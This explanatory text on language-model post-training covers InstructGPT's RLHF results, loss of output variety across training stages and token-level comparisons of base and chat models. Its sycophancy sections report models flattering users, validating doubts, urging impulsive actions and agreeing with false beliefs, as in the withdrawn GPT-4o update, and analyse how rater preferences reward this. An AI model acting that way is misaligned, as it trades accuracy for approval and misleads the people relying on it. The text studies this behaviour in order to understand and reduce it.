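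About 13,000 prompts had demonstrations, 33,000 had rankings, and 31,000 had no human labels and were used only for reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts. Most of the others came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. For each ranking prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11 per cent asked for ideas, so many had no single right answer.

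Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of model:

- plain GPT-3
- GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect
- GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations (the SFT model)
- InstructGPT, which had also gone through RLHF

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

### What each step added

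Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 per cent of the time. When GPT-3 was prompted, they preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining did.

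The table combines the paper's win rates with two scores from OpenAI's announcement. In closed tasks, such as summarising an article, the response should use only information in the prompt.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Prompted GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often raters preferred InstructGPT to it | 85% | 71% | 73% | – |
| Closed tasks with invented content | 41% | – | 8% | 17% |
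| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | – | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The four models' ratings follow the same order as the columns. However, InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 and the SFT model about equally often, so training on 13,000 demonstrations probably improved the ratings only modestly more than a good prompt did. The comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model does not perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two differed in their earlier training. The SFT model was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while InstructGPT started from a version trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

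The paper itself gives InstructGPT's rate of invented content as 21 per cent, about half of GPT-3's 41 per cent. Although raters preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model overall, it made things up more than twice as often on either figure. Length may be part of the reason. Half of the demonstrations for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, so the SFT model may have learned to answer briefly, and a short summary has less room for invention. OpenAI's instructions may also have contributed, because they told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling training data, then reversed that order for the final tests. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the demonstrations did not help, and InstructGPT scored twice as high as the SFT model.

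The type of example mattered more than the number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30 per cent of the time, and the T0 model only 27 per cent. These collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and short question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

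Some of the outputs resemble GPT-3's reply to the moon-landing prompt. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French, while InstructGPT began the story. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the difference, but they did not pick the best or worst outputs. They add that GPT-3 answered the code question about half of the time, a rare estimate of how often a base model continues a prompt in the way the user wanted.

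### Losses on standard benchmarks

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 without worked examples, and the model after reinforcement learning scored 43.7. On French-to-English translation, the score fell from 38.9 to 24.2.

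To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also raised the probability of passages drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. The scores recovered to 59.9 on SQuAD and 34.3 on translation, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion. Raters liked the models trained with and without this mixture about equally. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the version trained with it.

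A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as mixing pretraining passages into the training. In tests on the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value, which greatly reduced the reward but did not restore the scores on SQuAD and a second reading test. The penalty applies only to the model's responses to the training prompts, so it does little directly to preserve how the model handles other text. The pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

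### Whose preferences count

InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of the particular people who trained it. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the original contractors and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by contractors in the training data and 69.6 per cent of choices by the others. Two contractors agreed only about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward models did nearly as well as could be expected.

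The second group was recruited through the same companies as the first, so this check doesn't show that a wider public would agree. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. OpenAI's researchers also shaped the ratings by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases. The customers who supplied the prompts came largely from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, and the raters had to guess what these customers wanted.

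Most of the comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money, so the data can't show which prompts would have split the raters evenly. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the average preference may be the wrong target when people disagree, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

### Length, hedging and other matters of style

A recorded choice doesn't include the rater's reason. One rater may choose a longer answer because it covers more, and another because it looks thorough, but the reward model receives the same label from both. The label is equally ambiguous when raters prefer an answer with a confident tone or a neat layout. OpenAI's instructions for the final ratings asked for clear language and warned against overly long or rambling answers, but InstructGPT still gave long, hedging replies to simple questions.

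One prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and its distance from the pumpkin, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructing raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Hedged wording is easy to recognise as a sign of humility, and the reward model may have scored it higher even where the answer was clear.

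InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. At the theoretical optimum for this β, training would multiply the odds of a style over its alternative by more than 20,000, even if raters chose that style only 55 per cent of the time. Real training may not reach this optimum.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training data containing few prompts with false premises, so the behavior is not clear evidence that raters reward agreement.

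### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency to please or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring responses to quirks in the people who judge them, without improving the responses. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

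The update added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, though this was its own early assessment. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons.

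The case is clearer evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem, because part of the problem was that users approved of the model's behaviour.

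### How a preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how raters' choices can lead to a sycophantic model. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One possible response agrees, and another explains that muscle can't turn into fat. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, RLHF can make those responses more common.

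For a given prompt, let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ the average over the correcting ones, and Z the average over all responses. At the optimum, the change in the probability of agreement is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the model agrees with the user about muscle and fat 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. At β = 0.25, agreement rises to about 65 per cent. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would fall to about 3 per cent. A model that initially agreed once in a thousand responses would still agree less than 1 per cent of the time under the reward that favours agreement. A model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe from this effect, unless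 the reward gap is large compared with β.

More optimisation can reduce sycophancy. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user, and each of these scores 1. The other half are corrections, of which nine tenths are dull and score 0, while the rest are excellent and score 3. At β = 2, agreement rises to about 55 per cent because the average correction scores only 0.3. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, it falls to about 15 per cent because the few excellent corrections dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in either direction.

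The researchers also measured how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the language model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. They then scored the responses with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

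In a second test, Shapira and colleagues sampled several responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain for commercial models, since the reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters. They also used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so some of the gap may come from differences in style.

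They suggest, but have not tested, that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person may share the mistake. This effect would help explain why ChatGPT's feedback buttons were riskier than InstructGPT's ratings, since users judge answers to their own questions, while OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. In the muscle example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the bias exactly and leave agreement at 20 per cent. Of all the ways to stop agreement from increasing, this changes the RLHF optimum least, as measured by KL divergence. But it needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and they have not yet trained a model with the penalty.

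### Other sources of reward

Developers now combine human ratings with other signals. OpenAI says its signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. Developers also use language models to judge responses, as in Olmo 3's open-ended chat training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses using a written list of principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, which could avoid copying raters' biases.

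That benefit depends on where the judge's preferences come from, because a language model trained with RLHF may have learned to favor the same agreeable answers as its raters. Written principles also need tests and rewards that enforce them. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the update was released.

Verifiable rewards avoid this problem when a program can check the answer. A reward based on an answer key would mark the claim that muscle turns into fat as wrong, even if users liked it. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat a bias toward agreement in such a reward as a fault in the checker. But no answer key can settle whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, so developers still need a person or a model to judge that. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to its expert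 testers and to block a release over their concerns even when ordinary users' ratings were good.

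## How much variety each training stage removes

To measure variety, researchers sample many responses to one prompt and compare them. A rater who sees only two responses can judge which is better, but can't tell whether the model would give the next hundred users almost the same response. Researchers call a large fall in variety "diversity collapse".

### Measuring variety

Two responses can differ in wording, in meaning or in both. These invented answers to the moon-landing prompt have no words in common, but a child would learn much the same from either:

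- Astronauts flew to the moon, collected rocks and came home.
- Some brave explorers rode a rocket there, picked up stones, then returned safely.

The reverse can also happen. "The moon has air" and "The moon has no air" share almost every word but contradict each other.

To measure variety in wording, researchers count distinct sequences of tokens. The share of sequences that are distinct tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. A score called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this. If the responses contain T sequences, U of them distinct, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is

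EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in T random draws out of V. Averaging over sequences of one to five tokens gives a single figure.

Measuring variety in meaning requires an embedding model, which turns each response into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is the average distance over all pairs of responses. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. If the responses fall into groups, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between groups, the Vendi score is e raised to the entropy of the groups' shares of the responses.

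| How the 16 responses divide | Semantic diversity | Effective number (Vendi) |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0 | 1 |
| 15 and 1 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 12 and 4 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 16 |

An embedding model may place the two sentences about air close together, so researchers catch contradictions with a classifier that judges whether one response implies or contradicts another. The resulting score is near 0 when the responses imply each other, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

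If a program can check the answers, researchers can also count distinct final answers or report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Extra attempts help little when they are all alike. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that the entropy of individual tokens, which is easy to compute, captured neither the benefit of extra attempts nor the variety of strategies.

### Disagreement about the stage

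*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Kirk and colleagues that models trained with RLHF gave less varied responses than models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) measured how each step of post-training changed variety.

These and later studies disagree about which training stage causes the loss of variety. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, while others attributed it to DPO in stories and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. The studies used different models and training data, and those differences alone might explain the disagreement.

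### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3's intermediate models are public, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure variety after every stage. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three checkpoints of Think, three of Instruct (which answers without writing out its reasoning), and six versions of RL-Zero. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, removed any written reasoning, and compared the final answers.

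The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Demonstrations (SFT) | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The 16 responses to a prompt amounted to about 3.4 different ones on the Vendi score before post-training, and about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models.

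Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's demonstrations came from only two teacher models, whereas Instruct's came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Instruct therefore had more variety left when DPO began. DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points (more than a third) but only 4 of Think's 38 (about a tenth).

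However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Only 38 per cent of the variety was left at that point, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised it to 62 per cent. The −38 in the table is the combined effect of both rounds, so it doesn't show how much variety a base model would lose if it trained on the broader data alone. The two sets of demonstrations also differ in more than their sources. For example, Instruct's have no reasoning traces and include examples of calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more than two teachers, but they have not tested this by changing only the number of teachers.

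*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examines the effect of data more directly. It compares the chance that two samples from a model match with the chance that two samples from the target population match. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer the moon-landing prompt for a child and 20 per cent for an adult. Two people then choose the same kind of answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two samples from a model that writes for a child 97 per cent of the time match with probability 0.94, a gap of 0.26. In the experiments, more data from the target population brought all four models closer to the target, which is some evidence that narrowing isn't inherent to fine-tuning. This result leaves out responses that the scoring program couldn't read.

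The data had less influence on Olmo 3's final level of variety. Think and Instruct finished within four percentage points of each other, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply variety fell, but not how much remained. They suspect that raising the final level would take a different training objective.

RL-Zero's 93 per cent is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because training changed little else on many of the tasks, and a model that barely changes will keep its variety. On GSM8K, the base model got 56 per cent of the problems right at the first attempt, the six RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61 per cent, and Think got about 93 per cent. One version that trained for longer on code provides better evidence. It solved 66.5 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at the first attempt, compared with 1.6 per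 cent for the base model, and its responses were still slightly more varied than the base model's.

These figures all come from one model family at one size, and each checkpoint comes from a single training run, so the four-point recovery in Think's last stage is weak evidence that reinforcement learning restores variety. The sampling settings are a smaller concern. The base model's semantic diversity was 0.32 at the study's settings and 0.37 at the model's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1. That difference is much smaller than the losses in the table. Karouzos and colleagues did not repeat this check on the post-trained models.

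#### Suppressing the written reasoning

To test whether Think's written reasoning had narrowed its answers, Karouzos and colleagues started the response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered directly. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's parameters.

Their scores support this on most tasks but not on summaries. Without reasoning, the semantic diversity of summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially for two sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. On one of the news sets, a judge model rated Think's summaries better than the reference summaries 98 per cent of the time with reasoning and 50 per cent without it, so some of the new variety may consist of poor summaries. On the other 12 tasks, semantic diversity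 changed by less than 0.06, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's responses can vary because it makes many different mistakes, and losing that kind of variety is desirable. To separate it from other variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all responses and once over only the correct ones. Any drop in diversity among the correct responses is real narrowing, and they attribute the rest of the loss to the removal of errors.

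On HumanEval, semantic diversity fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the Instruct model. Among correct programs, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. About a tenth of the drop therefore reflects less variety among correct programs, and most of the base model's variety came from programs that failed in different ways.

The split is different for other tasks. Karouzos and colleagues classify 57 to 64 per cent of the loss of variety in mathematics as narrowing, and 83 per cent on IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy the same instruction. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, their text gives 38 per cent. But their scores imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, so 38 per cent looks more like the share due to removing errors. A comparison of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. The average distance between correct programs was 0.93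 for the base model and 0.59 for Think, where 1 means that two programs have no structural parts in common.

Comparing variety among correct responses is less reliable when the base model does badly. The measurement requires at least two correct responses to a problem, so the base model's average covers only the problems it solved more than once, which are probably the easier ones. Post-trained models solve more problems, so their average covers a different set.

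Even where narrowing caused most of the loss, the base model sometimes had little variety to lose. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that usually have one obvious method, the base model's correct solutions amounted to 1.7 different ones, compared with 1.3 for Think.

Variety among attempts helps when a user can sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both about 49 per cent accurate. RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

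Whether narrowing hurts users depends on the task. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compare the variety of a model's output with that of the available training data for the same task. They found that narrowing helped with code, because models more often wrote efficient programs. But models also wrote only positive reviews of books that had received mixed ones. Those reviews are less useful to a reader who wants to know why some people disliked a book.

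There may be a similar loss on PRISM, which tests models on contested values. Think and Instruct each retained only 22 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity there. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't show which viewpoints disappeared. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, which could reflect a real range of opinion or just inconsistency.

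### Better stories, but more alike

Stories have no answer key to separate errors from useful variety. Karouzos and colleagues gave the models prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, compared with 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's about 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

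The judge compared two stories at a time, so its ratings could not reflect how alike one model's 16 stories were. Language models can be poor judges of creative writing, and Karouzos and colleagues treat these ratings as supplementary evidence. Even so, the gap is large enough that the individual stories probably did improve.

In this model family, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations accounted for most of the loss of variety in creative writing and most of the rise in win rate. After this stage alone, Think had lost 56 per cent of the base model's variety and won 97 per cent of its comparisons, while Instruct had lost 49 per cent and won 93 per cent. DPO and reinforcement learning then removed another 7 percentage points of variety from Think and 13 from Instruct, and raised their win rates by half a point and four points respectively.

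Think's stories used a much wider range of word sequences than the base model's, even though their meanings were more alike. Its EAD score was 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model. Some of this increase may come from less repetition, since base models often repeat themselves and repeated passages lower the score.

We can't tell how much of the base model's variety readers would value. When asked for a story, GPT-3 sometimes wrote a summary or a copyright notice, and such outputs would raise semantic diversity without adding another story. The classifier's score also fell much less than semantic diversity did, from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct. The post-trained models' stories may therefore still differ in plot even if their themes and settings are similar.

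### Losing strategies under verifiable rewards

A model can keep giving correct final answers while losing other ways of reaching them, which matters for problems that its usual method can't solve. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked for such losses on the training questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, and kept a running count of the questions each model had solved at least once. For comparison, they drew the same number of attempts from each starting model without training it.

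Models undergoing reinforcement learning solved questions faster at first, but models without it eventually solved more. The models in training also gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had never solved. When every attempt at a question is wrong, all the attempts receive the same reward, so the question provides no signal about which to favour. Song and colleagues conclude that narrowing on the solved questions spread to the unsolved ones because the same parameters produce the answers to both. Losing variety among wrong answers can matter because a hard question may need an unusual guess.

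A training bonus for answers that had rarely appeared for a question reduced the loss of variety. A simple version of the bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently help on new ones. Versions that also penalised common answers improved results on new questions, whether the models had one attempt or several.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe a more severe failure, in which accuracy rose for a while during training and then dropped abruptly. They trained Qwen and Phi models on verifiable rewards with five common recipes, two of which penalised movement away from a reference model. They attribute the drop to training concentrating probability on one strategy, when solving a wide range of problems takes several.

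They count two solutions to a problem as the same strategy if training that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond in nearly the same way to training on other solutions. To check that this matches what people mean by a method, they had another language model label correct solutions to competition problems by method. Solutions with the same label reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions with different labels.

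This definition leads to a warning signal that a developer can compute during training. For each of G attempts at a problem, let v be the direction in which the model's token scores would have to change to make that attempt more likely. The index is

MEI = ‖v₁ + … + v_G‖² / (‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

The index is 1 when the directions are unrelated and G when they are identical. Huang and colleagues calculated an alarm threshold of 1.013 from models that had not yet started this training. In a run with GRPO, the index crossed the threshold early, well before accuracy dropped.

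Their remedy is to have another model suggest four methods for each training question, and to penalise any strategy whose probability grows faster than the others'. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3 4B scored 56.7 per cent with this training, against 43.3 per cent with the best ordinary recipe. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. The suggested methods alone did not improve on 43.3 per cent, so the benefit depended on keeping the strategies in balance. With 128 attempts at each problem, the advantage grew to 32.6 percentage points, as we would expect if the ordinary recipes had lost useful methods.

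Narrowing does not always cause such a drop. Huang and colleagues point out that their argument requires a wide range of possible answers, so accuracy need not collapse on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each, even if one strategy takes over. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports a milder loss on planning and routing problems, which have many valid solutions but few good ones. Ordinary GRPO reached 40.1 per cent on a measure of solution quality, compared with 43.9 per cent for a method designed to preserve several solutions. These scores do not directly show how many solutions either method kept.

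Olmo 3's results seem to conflict with these, since Think regained a little variety during reinforcement learning. But Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers, while Huang and colleagues studied the methods used within the reasoning. Two lines of reasoning can use different methods and end in the same short explanation. Huang and colleagues also kept training until accuracy failed, whereas the Allen Institute released a model that still worked well. Think may therefore have lost methods that comparing final answers wouldn't reveal, or its training may have ended before a collapse began.

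## Which words change: token-by-token comparisons

Comparing whole responses shows how much variety a model has lost, but not where in the text it was lost. To find out where, researchers compare the base and chat models at every token of the same response.

Lin and colleagues had a chat model answer a request, taking the most likely token each time. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model wrote next. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

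In 1,000 answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 77.7 per cent of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were in its top three. Two other pairs of models, whose chat versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, gave similar results. Lin and colleagues call tokens outside the base model's top three "shifted". They put the share of shifted tokens at 5 to 7 per cent for the three pairs, though for Llama 2 the share is nearly 8 per cent by their figures.

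The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried information were usually not shifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length were mostly the base model's first choices too.

The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's words had an average rank below 5 in the base model's list, and by the end the base model's probability for them could be close to 1. This fits the moon-landing example, where the first word largely determines whether a list or an explanation follows.

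### Prompting with three styled examples

If post-training mainly changes style and opening words, a prompt that supplies the style should have much the same effect. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant and three example answers. The answers start by engaging with the question, go through numbered points where that makes sense, and end with a friendly summary. In one, the assistant comforts a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money, explains the ethical problem, and suggests something constructive.

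OpenAI's models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Base model, plain template | Base model, URIAL prompt | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With plainly written examples and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. Its answers were also shorter, at 87 words compared with 200 with URIAL, so the judges may have rewarded length and presentation as well as substance. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for post-training, which they say coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need.

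URIAL did less well when it was retested on more models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with their official chat versions on MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores the replies to a question and a follow-up question. The chat version had the higher average in all nine comparisons, though the prompted base model scored higher on the first question in two of them. The prompted base models had more trouble with the follow-up questions. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first questions and 5.04 on the follow-ups, while the chat version scored about 9 on both.

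URIAL's examples each contain a single exchange, which probably explains part of this drop. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the chat version. Adding more good examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

The sampling settings also mattered. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of 0 and a penalty on repeated words. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so its most likely continuation must often have been an answer even without examples. At a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, even the prompted base model did worse, while the chat version's scores hardly changed.

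### The branching factor

Ranks don't show how widely a model spreads its probability. For that, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. If a response has N tokens and the distribution over whole responses has entropy H, then

B = e^(H/N)

Two invented cases, each with two tokens, show how it works:

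- Four equally likely first tokens, then only one possible second token: average entropy (1.39 + 0)/2 = 0.69, so B = 2.
- One token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 each time: average entropy 0.17, so B = 1.18.

The branching factor is roughly the number of realistic options at each step, and the options multiply from one step to the next. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 2.4 gives about 40 million effective continuations, and a factor of 1.2 gives about 38. Many of the 40 million would differ only in wording, so the count is a poor measure of variety in meaning.

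Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The chat models' branching factors were typically 2 to 5 times lower than the base models'. At the start of some responses, the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2. Only the chat models received their prompts in the chat template, so these figures combine the effects of the template and the training.

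The gap also depends on the task and the settings. On science and engineering questions, at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the chat version. The same test shows that a narrow distribution makes a model's accuracy less sensitive to looser sampling. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and removed the top-p limit, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while the chat model's fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent. They describe the chat models' losses as typically below 10 per cent, but the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B lost about 20 per cent of its score.

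Measured by branching factor, the stage of training that narrows a model most can differ between models of the same family. When OLMo 2 models wrote stories, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor more in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3 per cent, compared with 20.5 for DPO), while DPO reduced it more in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 for fine-tuning).

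The branching factor also falls as base models write, though it starts higher than in chat models. To separate this decline from the effect of post-training, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens. In both base and chat models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Braverman and colleagues had found that entropy in GPT-2 instead rose with length. One possible reason for the difference is that a top-p of 0.9 removes the rare tokens that can send a long output off course.

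### A few opening words

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training narrows a model largely by making it begin with words like "Sure", after which even a base model has few likely continuations. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write a response, but let the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supply one word wherever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after them.

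The large model had no post-training, so its narrow continuations must already have been available in the base model. But the words that prompted them were chosen by a small post-trained model and added where the large model was least certain. The test therefore shows that a few well-placed words are enough to narrow the continuations, but it doesn't show that any polite opening would have the same effect.

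### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues regard their token counts as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues' proposal that post-training teaches a model little beyond the format of its replies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters and critics have therefore often argued about different claims.

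The token counts can understate how much the two models differ, because they give every token the same weight. Suppose a chat model answers the moon-landing prompt in 60 tokens, and the base model would choose a different token only at the first position. The models agree on 98 per cent of the tokens, yet the base model on its own might have written a list of requests. The comparison can't show this because it gives the base model the chat model's earlier words at every step.

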